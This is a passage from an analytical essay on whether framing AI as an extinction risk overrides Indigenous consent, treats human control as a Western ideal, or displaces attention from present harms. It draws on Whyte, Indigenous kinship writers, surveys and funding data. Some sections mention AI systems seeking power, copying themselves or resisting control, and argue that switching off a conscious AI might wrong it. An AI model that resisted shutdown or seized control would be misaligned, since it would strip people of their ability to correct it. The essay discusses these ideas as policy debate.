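Whyte's other main example is a carbon-offset project in Uganda. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus trees on Mount Elgon to offset the emissions of Dutch power companies. Whyte quotes a report by Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who found that the Authority violently drove out the Benet, the Indigenous people of the mountain, and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. He also quotes a member of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who told a journalist in 2020 that there was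 no time to argue about social justice.

The danger was real in both cases. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and the climate is warming. Whyte's examples therefore don't challenge the claim that people value survival. They count against concluding that a danger justifies a particular measure, especially if the people who bear the measure's burdens never agreed to it.

Warnings about AI often include both presumptions, because extinction allows no trial and error, and some campaigners think only a few years remain. So it is fair to ask whether anyone has already used an AI emergency to override Indigenous peoples.

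Governments have come close. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency, and a few days later he told the World Economic Forum that he would use emergency powers to get power plants for AI built quickly. That April the US Interior Department cut some environmental reviews of energy and mining projects from about a year to 14 days. Its emergency procedure gave tribes seven days to comment on damage to historic and sacred places.

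In December 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a complex of AI data centres in Alberta with a planned cost of about 70 billion Canadian dollars. The next month Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, objected in an open letter to the province's premier that the project was on his people's traditional territory and that nobody had properly consulted them. Some other First Nations have sought a share in data centres, so the complaint is about consent more than the technology.

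Both cases fit Whyte's pattern, but neither emergency was about extinction. The American government worried about an electricity shortage and competition with China, and Alberta wanted investment. A survival-first measure such as a three-year pause on training larger models would reduce demand for new sites. Whyte's argument therefore counts more heavily against people who want to build AI fast than against people who want to stop. But it also applies to people who fear catastrophe if they claim that a careful country must build powerful AI before a reckless one does, because their fear then becomes a reason to clear the land.

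A harder case is a safety measure that does need a particular site. A government might want to test dangerous models in a secure laboratory on land that a treaty reserves for an Indigenous nation, and expect the laboratory to lower the risk of extinction over ten years by 0.1 percentage points, as in the example of the pause. If consultation delayed the laboratory by six months, it would be expected to save 410,000 fewer lives, a twentieth of the original 8.2 million.

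Anyone who trusts the estimate will find it hard to wait, but an official who had made up the 0.1 would get the same answer. Almost any guess about a large enough disaster can seem to justify acting without another people's consent, which is why Whyte's history is relevant even when the danger is real. The same problem is a reason to look for a different site, and to start talking to the nation years before the need is urgent. Governments often cause such delays themselves by ignoring a treaty until the construction crews are ready.

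Whyte proposes an "epistemology of coordination" instead, in which people judge how well they can respond to change by the state of their kinship relationships. He means bonds of care, consent and reciprocity, including bonds with animals and land. If those bonds are strong, people can act together without sacrificing anyone. He admits that these bonds take time to form and that ecosystems may not recover in the meantime.

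This is the hardest part of his argument to apply to AI. If a catastrophe might come in five years and trust takes twenty to build, waiting for trust risks everyone's lives, including those of the people whose trust is needed. Others have abused claims of urgency, but later warnings can still be real, and people should still respond to them.

Yet the AI measures that would matter most need coordination anyway. To verify a joint limit on AI training, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors in, and neither will quickly do that for a country it deeply distrusts. Whyte's advice to build relationships early is therefore practical as well as moral here.

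### What survivors can teach

Whyte gives several examples of knowledge that helped people through a collapse. In the mid-twentieth century the US government moved many Indigenous families to large cities. Some women there ran households where newcomers could find food, a bed, healing and news from home. The researcher Susan Lobo calls these women urban clan mothers. Much earlier, the Anishinaabe and their Haudenosaunee neighbours made the Dish with One Spoon treaty, which gave each side responsibilities for caring for the environment they shared.

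Such knowledge would be valuable in a disaster that left people alive. If an AI-assisted attack shut down electricity and bank payments for a month, a neighbourhood with a few households like those Lobo describes would cope better than one where nobody knew anybody. But this knowledge would not stop an engineered pathogen from spreading, and it would be useless after extinction. The evidence is also biased, because only peoples with survivors can pass on what they learned. Peoples who left no survivors may have tried the same methods that helped the Potawatomi through removal.

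Outsiders should be careful about turning this experience into a general guide to resilience. In *Silence as the Root of American Indian Humor*, Gross (2007) points out that every American Indian nation is different, and that what he writes about the Anishinaabe may not apply to others. Chipato and Chandler warn that even hopeful accounts of Indigenous and Black futures can slide back into modern habits of governing and assimilating people. For example, a ministry might borrow the clan mothers' methods for its emergency plans while still refusing their nations any say over land.

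Indigenous writers also disagree about how much past survival proves. Whyte calls climate change bad but "not unprecedented". Sheila Watt-Cloutier, a former chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Council, agrees that climate change cannot be separated from earlier colonial assaults, but she says its speed and intensity are a big part of why Inuit are having trouble adapting. The writer Leanne Simpson is also concerned about speed. She says Indigenous peoples have always been able to adapt, but their stories and oral tradition cannot keep up with the present pace. AI is developing even faster than the climate is changing, so this concern is even more worrying for anyone who hopes that past experience will be enough.

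Jeannette Armstrong, a Syilx writer whom Whyte also quotes, is less confident than the researcher on the Oxford podcast that her people will always be here. She says that if human beings fail in their duty to care for the land, "we won't be here", and that we are already a long way in that direction. She therefore already accepts that extinction is possible, but she attributes the danger to a failure of responsibility rather than to a dangerous invention, as in most AI warnings.

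They also disagree about how to treat the people who now fear an apocalypse of their own. TallBear accepts a colleague's description of her mood as "hostile joy", and thinks better relations require settlers to return stolen land and resources. The Choctaw writer and retired bishop Steven Charleston is more conciliatory in *We Survived the End of the World* (excerpted in Spirituality & Practice). He looks for "a sliver of common ground" where "both the abused and abuser" can stand, if they are honest about the past. Charleston might join a campaign against dangerous AI for the sake of that common ground, but TallBear might first ask its leaders what they plan to return.

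## Is human control over AI a culturally specific ideal?

Under survival-first framing, the goal is to keep AI under human control as well as to survive. Some critics accept the goal of survival but object to control, which they regard as the latest form of an old Western ambition to master nature and the peoples whom Europeans treated as part of it. If they are right, a policy based on the need for control favors one culture's view of how people should live among other beings, and so fails the test of neutral justification.

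### The ideal of mastery

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood described this ambition in detail in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993). She argued that Western thinkers since Plato have divided the world into unequal pairs, such as reason and nature, man and woman, or master and slave. Those who placed themselves on the superior side exaggerated their difference from the other, denied depending on it, and valued it only for its uses. For example, a plantation owner lived off enslaved workers while insisting that they couldn't manage without him.

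Plumwood was not writing about AI, but others have made the connection. An article in the magazine Noema asks whether algorithms "spun from the same philosophical thread" will keep people on the course by which the modern West ravaged nature and broke up communities. Bareis and colleagues reviewed the academic literature on existential risk and found a related habit. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans and present the two as rivals. The comparison goes back to Alan Turing's "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Anyone who sees people and machines as rivals will naturally ask which should dominate.

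In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and two other Indigenous writers reject that picture. They were answering a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who criticised Silicon Valley's ambitions but still put human flourishing first. They would rather treat AI systems as kin than as tools or slaves, and bring them into a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, rivers and stones.

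Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, judges relationships by *pono*, roughly balance or rightness. She says that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases the wealth and *mana* (power and prestige) of its developers, and that this one-sided arrangement also upsets relations among people. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite uses the philosopher Jim Cheney's phrase "epistemology of control" for a way of knowing that treats humans and everything else as exploitable resources. She quotes the Dakota thinker Vine Deloria Jr., who said that anyone with enough brute force can make a living thing perform like a machine, and that the result is slavery. Kite also points out that computers are made of minerals, so people who enter a relationship with AI also enter one with the mines.

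All four writers belong to peoples whom scientists and preachers once declared non-human. They argue that treating anything human-like as a slave corrupts every human relationship the practice touches, including the master's. Their evidence is the history of slavery, which may not apply to machines that feel nothing, though nobody knows for certain which machines, if any, will have feelings.

Indigenous people disagree about the kinship proposal. Archer Pechawis, the Plains Cree contributor, put the idea to mostly Native friends at a dinner party in early 2018. Most of them opposed it, some vehemently, and one wrote afterwards that AI had already advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a keeper of the Cree language, began working out what to call such a relative (*nisîmis* for a younger brother or sister). He would accept an AI as kin conditionally, and observed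 that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) grew out of two workshops in Hawaii. It warns against master-slave relations with AI, but also insists that there is no single Indigenous perspective.

### Ubuntu, Confucius and the Dao

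In *From Rationality to Relationality*, the researcher Sabelo Mhlambi criticises a different Western idea, that people are persons because they can reason. He contrasts it with Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Ubuntu holds that someone is a person because of how she cultivates her relations with others. Mhlambi therefore sees the harms of automated decisions as violations of relational personhood, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) explains. For example, a bank's software might refuse a loan to a woman who has always borrowed and repaid through her neighbours' savings club, because it scores only her own bank account and leaves out the relationships that make her a good borrower.

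In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song finds much less panic about existential risk from AI in China than in the West. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, which brought philosophers together to discuss the subject. She explains that Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all deny people a supreme place in the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so an advanced AI could be just another kind of super-being, and some scholars think of AI as a possible companion or friend. The *I Ching*, a classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, describes constant change as normal, which may make an uncertain future less frightening.

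Song also gives a plainer reason, which is that many of these philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. Someone who doubts a danger exists may be calm about it without having unusual values. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang takes the possibility seriously, and he is alarmed. His *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019) argues that the danger will come from an AI that can reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules. According to the newsletter ChinAI, he regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as an existential risk and wants baseline safety conditions for it. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), from a Chinese institute called the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, gives a similar warning and suggests that a superintelligence might see people much as people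 see ants.

### Stopping, governing and mastering

In these arguments "control" can mean any of three things:

- **Stopping power** is the ability to halt or correct a particular system, as a driver can brake a car.
- **Self-government** is a people's power to run its own affairs, including which machines it uses and on what terms.
- **Mastery** is a way of relating to the world in which people stand above everything else and treat it as material for their own purposes.

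A person or country can have one of these without the others. A farmer who tethers her goat at night has stopping power over it, but she may love the goat and think she owes it a good life. A country that buys all its software from abroad may be able to switch that software off in every office and still depend on foreign companies for nearly everything its government does.

Most of the critics attack mastery, and several of them ask for more control in another sense.

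| Critic | What the critic attacks | What the critic would have people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kite | Treating humans and non-humans as exploitable resources | How to build machines responsibly, from the mine onwards |
| Pechawis | AI that serves governments and companies without public accountability | Which values go into AI, partly by training Indigenous developers |
| The Indigenous Protocol working group | Relations like those of master and slave | How anyone collects and uses Indigenous data |
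| Mhlambi | Defining persons by their rationality | How to build AI fairly, even if consensus takes time |
| Song | Placing people above nature | When to guide AI and when to suppress it |

Song writes that, from the viewpoint of unity with nature, AI should be "guided and sometimes suppressed", which is possible only if people can stop it. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Mhlambi said that a search for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that he thought this was fine. People who fear a catastrophe have also been asking for slower development, though for other reasons.

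People who regard an AI as kin could also keep the power to stop it. When a grandfather can no longer see well enough to drive, his family may take away his car keys and still respect him. They should talk to him first and leave him as much independence as is safe, and they would wrong him if they treated him as an object, even if they were right about the keys. The kinship critics therefore object to how and why people control AI, but their objection does not show that people should let a dangerous system run.

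Deloria, whom Lewis and colleagues quote on respect, also makes a harder demand, that people accept self-discipline towards other forms of life and seek covenants with them on terms agreeable to both sides. To make a covenant with an AI system, people would need some way to tell whether the system understood its promise and meant to keep it. If the system were much more powerful than they were, they would also need a remedy for a broken promise. Indigenous nations in North America have made many treaties that the stronger party later ignored, so they have at least as much reason as anyone to want that remedy.

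Opponents of mastery have a further reason to worry about a runaway AI. Bostrom's imagined machine, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, treats rivers, animals and people purely as material for its own purpose. Plumwood and Kite condemn this attitude, and the machine would not be restrained by any dependence on those below it. Pechawis has a similar concern. He fears machines that follow the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, repeating their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and less accountability. He isn't worried about "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

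### How much control does survival require?

To prevent a catastrophe, people need to be able to stop any system that could cause one, at least until they have good reason to trust it. They don't need to direct everything it does or believe that humans are the highest form of life.

People need some self-government to keep control of an AI system, because an off switch is useless if they depend too heavily on the system to turn it off. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply for 20 years, and the engineers who could work the pumps by hand retire. The council can still switch the system off, but the town would lose its water. To be able to switch it off safely, the town has to decide to keep training and paying people to do a job that the machine does better.

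Some advocates of human control go further and insist that humans must always rank above machines, however wise and kind the machines become. That ideal is contested. A Daoist might welcome guidance from a digital immortal, much as people of other religions accept guidance from a god. If the guide could be trusted and its followers could leave, their choice would not threaten anyone's survival, so a neutral standard would give no grounds for forbidding it.

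If an AI system were conscious and could suffer or had plans of its own, switching it off might wrong it, and the comparison with slavery would be more than a metaphor. A government could still restrain a conscious machine that threatened people's lives, as it restrains dangerous humans. But it would owe the machine some justification, and it could not keep using the machine just because that was profitable.

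Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has moved away from the ideal of human mastery over AI. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he proposes that engineers build AI systems that care for people as mothers care for their children. He thinks such a system would not want to remove its maternal instincts even if it could rewrite its code. He also thinks human oversight alone could not restrain a rogue "AI mother", so other AI mothers would have to do it.

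Hinton's picture of AI as a mother to humans is no more neutral than the ideal of human mastery, since plenty of adults would hate to live as the children of a machine. But it shows that someone can fear extinction without wanting people to be AI's masters. People would still need to be able to switch the system off, because engineers might get the maternal instincts wrong on their first attempt and would need to find out in time.

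### What people say they want

Philosophers may not speak for the people who share their traditions. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed ordinary Chinese and American people for *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. The researchers started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to think of the self as separate from its surroundings, while Chinese people tend to think of it as connected to them. They expected African Americans, who are familiar with both outlooks, to fall in between.

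In a pilot study, participants chose among seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes. A score of 1 meant that the environment should ideally strongly influence the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people each read about one imagined future AI system. It might run a home, look after people's health, help a team at work, teach, protect wildlife or find faults on an assembly line. They then rated how important it was for people to have control over what the system does and a sense of connection with it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"). Finally, they chose the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs, such as one with little autonomy or one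 with autonomy. The percentages below come from the average scores for five of those pairs.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, out of 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
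| AI should need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI should act with spontaneity | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| AI should interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The cultural groups differed much more about connection than about control. The Chinese respondents rated control 0.49 points lower than the European Americans did, and connection 1.20 points higher. Cultural group accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in ratings of control, against 17 percent for connection. The Chinese average for control was 3.72, below the average of 4.01 across all three groups but well above the midpoint of 3. Ge and colleagues say that it "still reflects a desire to have control over AI".

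The answers about autonomy are harder for defenders of control to explain. About half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that sets the terms on which it deals with people, which sounds like the opposite of control. Across the whole sample, people who rated control as less important also tended to want AI with more capacity to influence them. But people can still be able to stop an autonomous system. A taxi passenger may be glad to let the driver choose the route and the conversation, and still want to be able to get out.

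The study included no question about whether people should be able to switch off an AI system. All six scenarios were useful everyday applications, and none involved a system that resisted correction or threatened lives. Someone might want a warm, spontaneous assistant at home and also want the government to shut down a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. The survey is therefore decent evidence that cultures differ in the relationship people want with AI, but very weak evidence about whether they differ on people's ability to shut it down.

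Even the difference in everyday preferences is uncertain. The Chinese respondents were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, against 40), and 70 percent of them were men, against 46 percent. These differences explain little of the gap in control. The averages were 4.21 in one country and 3.72 in the other, and the gap was still 0.44 after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But people in East Asia also tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, which could exaggerate the gap. That tendency could not explain the result for connection, because the two averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint.

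Ge and colleagues surveyed people in only two countries, at a time when most people had little experience of AI agents. The researchers mention Cree, Lakota and Hawaiian traditions but surveyed none of those peoples separately. A better test of the charge against survival-first framing would ask people in many countries whether anyone should be able to halt a dangerous system, and whom they would trust to do it.

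### China's government and Indigenous data

Chinese officials insist on human control at least as much as Western campaigners do. In 2021 a government expert committee issued ethical norms that give people the right to stop interacting with AI or suspend a system's operation at any time, and that require AI always to stay under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, repeats that requirement. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework whose list of future risks includes AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to seize control from people. Two months later Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

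Critics could reply that these documents record the priorities of a state rather than the wisdom of a culture, and that states favour control of every kind. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology has often meant technology that doesn't depend on foreigners, which is closer to national autonomy than to being able to shut a system down. Song adds that human-centred thinking is prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so officials there may have adopted a Western ideal as the country industrialised.

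Still, the habit of mastery has roots in China too. In the third century BCE the Confucian philosopher Xunzi asked, on a common translation, why people should praise Heaven when they could regulate its workings and use them. More than two thousand years later, Mao's government urged people to conquer nature. Some of the sharpest critics of mastery have been Westerners, including Plumwood and Cheney, from whom Kite took her phrase. People disagree about mastery within cultures as well as between them, so "Western" is a poor label for one side of the argument.

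Indigenous organisations also demand control, and use that word. The seventh guideline in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's position paper is that Indigenous communities "must control how their data is solicited, collected, analysed and operationalized". They should decide when to share recordings of a language and when to protect them. Such self-government is compatible with the kinship proposals in the same paper, because a people that refuses to be anyone's property need not want to own everything else.

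The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that writers on Ubuntu often challenge the liberal model of privacy as each person's right to control her own data. If a man sends his DNA to a testing company, he reveals something about his sister's risk of disease, so his consent alone shouldn't be enough. Relational thinkers want other people to have a say too, which spreads human control more widely without giving it up.

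In a short story in the position paper, the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf imagines strict self-government in a future Hawaii that has regained its independence. Every visitor must use an AI guide, the authorities penalise people who speak other languages in most public places, and a social credit score encourages respectful behaviour. The story is not a policy proposal, but the islanders in it care about who sets the rules and have no objection to using AI to control tourists.

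### Control by whom?

The objection fails as a claim that the ability to stop AI is a Western ideal. Song wants to be able to suppress AI, the Chinese government has made human control a principle, and none of the kinship writers asks for machines that nobody can stop. But the term "human control" obscures which humans have that control, and this part of the objection stands.

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi relies on a model that runs on an American company's servers in Virginia. The company can shut the model down, and an American court might order it to. The hospital can only stop using it. If the company changes the model in a way that harms patients in Kenya, the Kenyan government can complain, or perhaps block the service and leave the hospital without it. All of this counts as human control, although the people most affected have hardly any. Tech Policy Press's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired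 AI Framework* argues more generally that many approaches to AI governance assume strong regulators and a domestic AI industry, which countries that start at a disadvantage may lack.

A 2023 article in the Taipei Times asked whose control the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause had in mind, and who would "stand for humanity" during the pause. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models turns the country's technology giants into "essential partners in control". How far the framing strengthens those companies is a separate dispute. The commentary also endorses China's official position that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI. That demand is fair, though the Chinese government allows its own citizens little say in how it governs AI.

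The writer C. S. Lewis argued in 1943 that what we call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. His point also applies to AI. A system that reliably obeys its owner is safer for the owner, but if the owner is a landlord or a government, tenants or minorities may fear it more than a disobedient one.

It matters a great deal who has the power to shut down a dangerous AI system, because they have to notice the danger and be willing to act. A company may hesitate to shut down its most profitable product, and a government may hesitate to shut down a weapon. A defender of survival-first framing can answer that somebody must be able to stop the system, and that it hardly matters who if everyone's life is at stake, but this is true only in the last minutes before a disaster.

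Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of the switch has a 30 percent chance of failing to act in time. If five holders could each stop the system and their failures were independent, all five would fail about one time in 400. But more holders would also mean more false alarms. If each had a 2 percent chance of stopping the system needlessly in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 2 percent to almost 10 percent.

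Real failures are not independent. Five executives who live in the same city and own shares in the same companies might all miss the same danger. People with different interests and experience are less likely to fail together, so someone who cares only about survival has a reason to share the power to stop AI beyond the companies and countries that build it. But that reason supports giving Kenyans or the Lakota an off switch only if they would catch dangers that others miss. If they want one because AI will affect their own affairs, they are claiming self-government, and a concern for survival doesn't settle whether that claim is justified.

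## Does attention to extinction displace attention to present harms?

Many people who want a say over AI already have complaints about it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper objected within days, in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They wanted the debate to include immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

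The statement named three problems that the letter left out: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Its authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. They also thought talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to blame the machine instead of its maker. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, for example, a public that fears rogue minds may ask what the chatbot wanted when it should ask why the company released it.

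Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, made the point about values in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". A man arrested because of a false face match, for example, cannot wait until the risk from superintelligence is resolved before dealing with his arrest.

That June an editorial in *Nature* also told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Emily Bender, who had co-written *Stochastic Parrots*, and Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that AI already enables routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They wanted regulators to rely on research into such harms rather than on "glorified press releases about existential risks".

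Five bioethicists, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), give the fullest academic version of this objection in *AI and the falling sky*. The paper begins with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head. The hare concludes that the earth is ending, and soon every animal in the forest is running towards the sea. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues think predictions of extinction spread in the same way, faster than the evidence warrants, and make every other problem look small. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they ask why anyone would worry about algorithmic bias when facing a robot apocalypse.

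Jecker and colleagues give examples of what people might overlook. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. Police forces and courts use racially biased software to predict crime and decide on parole. Jecker and colleagues also think that fear of AI draws attention from other threats to humanity, and they find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They still want people to take extinction seriously, and ask for a "wide-angle lens" that includes it along with everything else.

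Attention to extinction displaces present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would have got without the warnings. It isn't enough that extinction gets more attention than it used to, or even more than discrimination does. The charge can therefore be divided into four claims, which need different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Journalists who cover extinction publish less about present harms.
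- Funders who pay for research on extinction spend less on present harms.
- Legislators who act against extinction do less about present harms.

### What a headline does to people's worries

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not quietly choose the most convenient result afterwards.

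Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

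The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
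|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm. But in Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as critics would predict. That result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third study, which was larger, the effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction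 effect remains possible.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Bias, misinformation and lost jobs remained their main concerns even after they had read about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but the design has limits. Participants using a rating scale can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one afternoon for AI has to choose between them. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of a story about something else. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, while the public has been hearing these warnings for years. Above all, Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion in two rich countries, which tells us little about what funders and legislators do, or what people think elsewhere.

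### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did force people to choose in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want governments to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and were looking for messages that would get the public to demand it. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

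Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores higher the more often people pick it as most compelling and the less often they pick it as least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. They also tested only three messages about extinction, and others might do better.

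If this result is right, warnings about extinction are probably not drawing many ordinary people away from other causes. Inequality, which is closer to the concerns in DAIR's statement, also scored poorly, so campaigners against it may have trouble mobilising people even if nobody mentions extinction.

But the finding also supports the critics in one way. Lobbyists and officials have more influence over policy on an issue when most voters do not consider it important. In the June 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people in five countries ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. A few well-connected people who fear extinction could therefore change a government's priorities without changing public opinion, and an experiment on the public would not detect this.

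### News coverage and searches

Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist news coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That supports the claim that journalists like such stories, but it doesn't establish what editors would have printed instead. Coverage of the May 2023 extinction statement harmed people suffering from AI if it replaced an investigation of a welfare algorithm, but not if it replaced celebrity news. To find out whether such displacement occurs, researchers would have to compare how often newspapers covered present harms before and after each major warning, allowing for the overall growth in AI coverage.

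Google searches are easier to count than news coverage, but they measure only what readers look for. In the months after the warnings of spring 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose, while searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches for copyright tended to be lower when searches for extinction were higher, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, tended to be higher. These patterns may have other causes, such as a lawsuit that made the news in the same month.

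The warnings may even have helped their critics find an audience. Bender and two other prominent sceptics, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, each gained many Twitter followers around the time the warnings were in the news. A reporter covering such a warning usually wants a quotation from someone who disagrees, and that person can use the opportunity to talk about discrimination.

Since then, a present harm has attracted far more interest than extinction. In the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected from August 2021 to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" reached a small peak when the 2023 statement came out and barely changed during the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after each of three deaths that the press linked to chatbots. The last jump, in August 2025, followed reports about the death of Adam Raine,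 a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political engagement, but the data show little sign that extinction dominates public curiosity about AI.

### Research money

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grants to organisations like hers were growing at the time. The table compares some of their grants from before and after the warnings, each divided by the number of years it was meant to cover.

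| Recipient | Funder | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur Foundation | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms and the public interest in AI. In October 2025, another group of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on existential risk from AI, invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research. These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so they do not show which side has more money. But they make it hard to believe that fear of extinction has deprived work on present harms of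 private funding.

The main reason is probably that the money comes from different people. Open Philanthropy's donors made their fortune in technology and came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. If they lost interest in extinction, they might give the money to malaria prevention or animal welfare rather than to DAIR.

Researchers' time is a more plausible case of displacement. A doctoral student who spends five years working to prevent a rogue AI cannot spend those years studying biased welfare software. Some students would have studied bias if the other field had not offered better pay and more prestige, but we can't work out how many from grant figures. The table has the same problem, because these organisations might have received even more if nobody had worried about extinction.

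Public institutions have to set their priorities more openly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that its priorities would include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms. Its decision on bias looks like what the critics had predicted, an official body setting discrimination aside to concentrate on catastrophe, but the wish to please Washington may explain it better than fear of extinction does. The announcement came three days after the American vice-president attacked AI regulation in a speech in Paris.

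### Laws and governments

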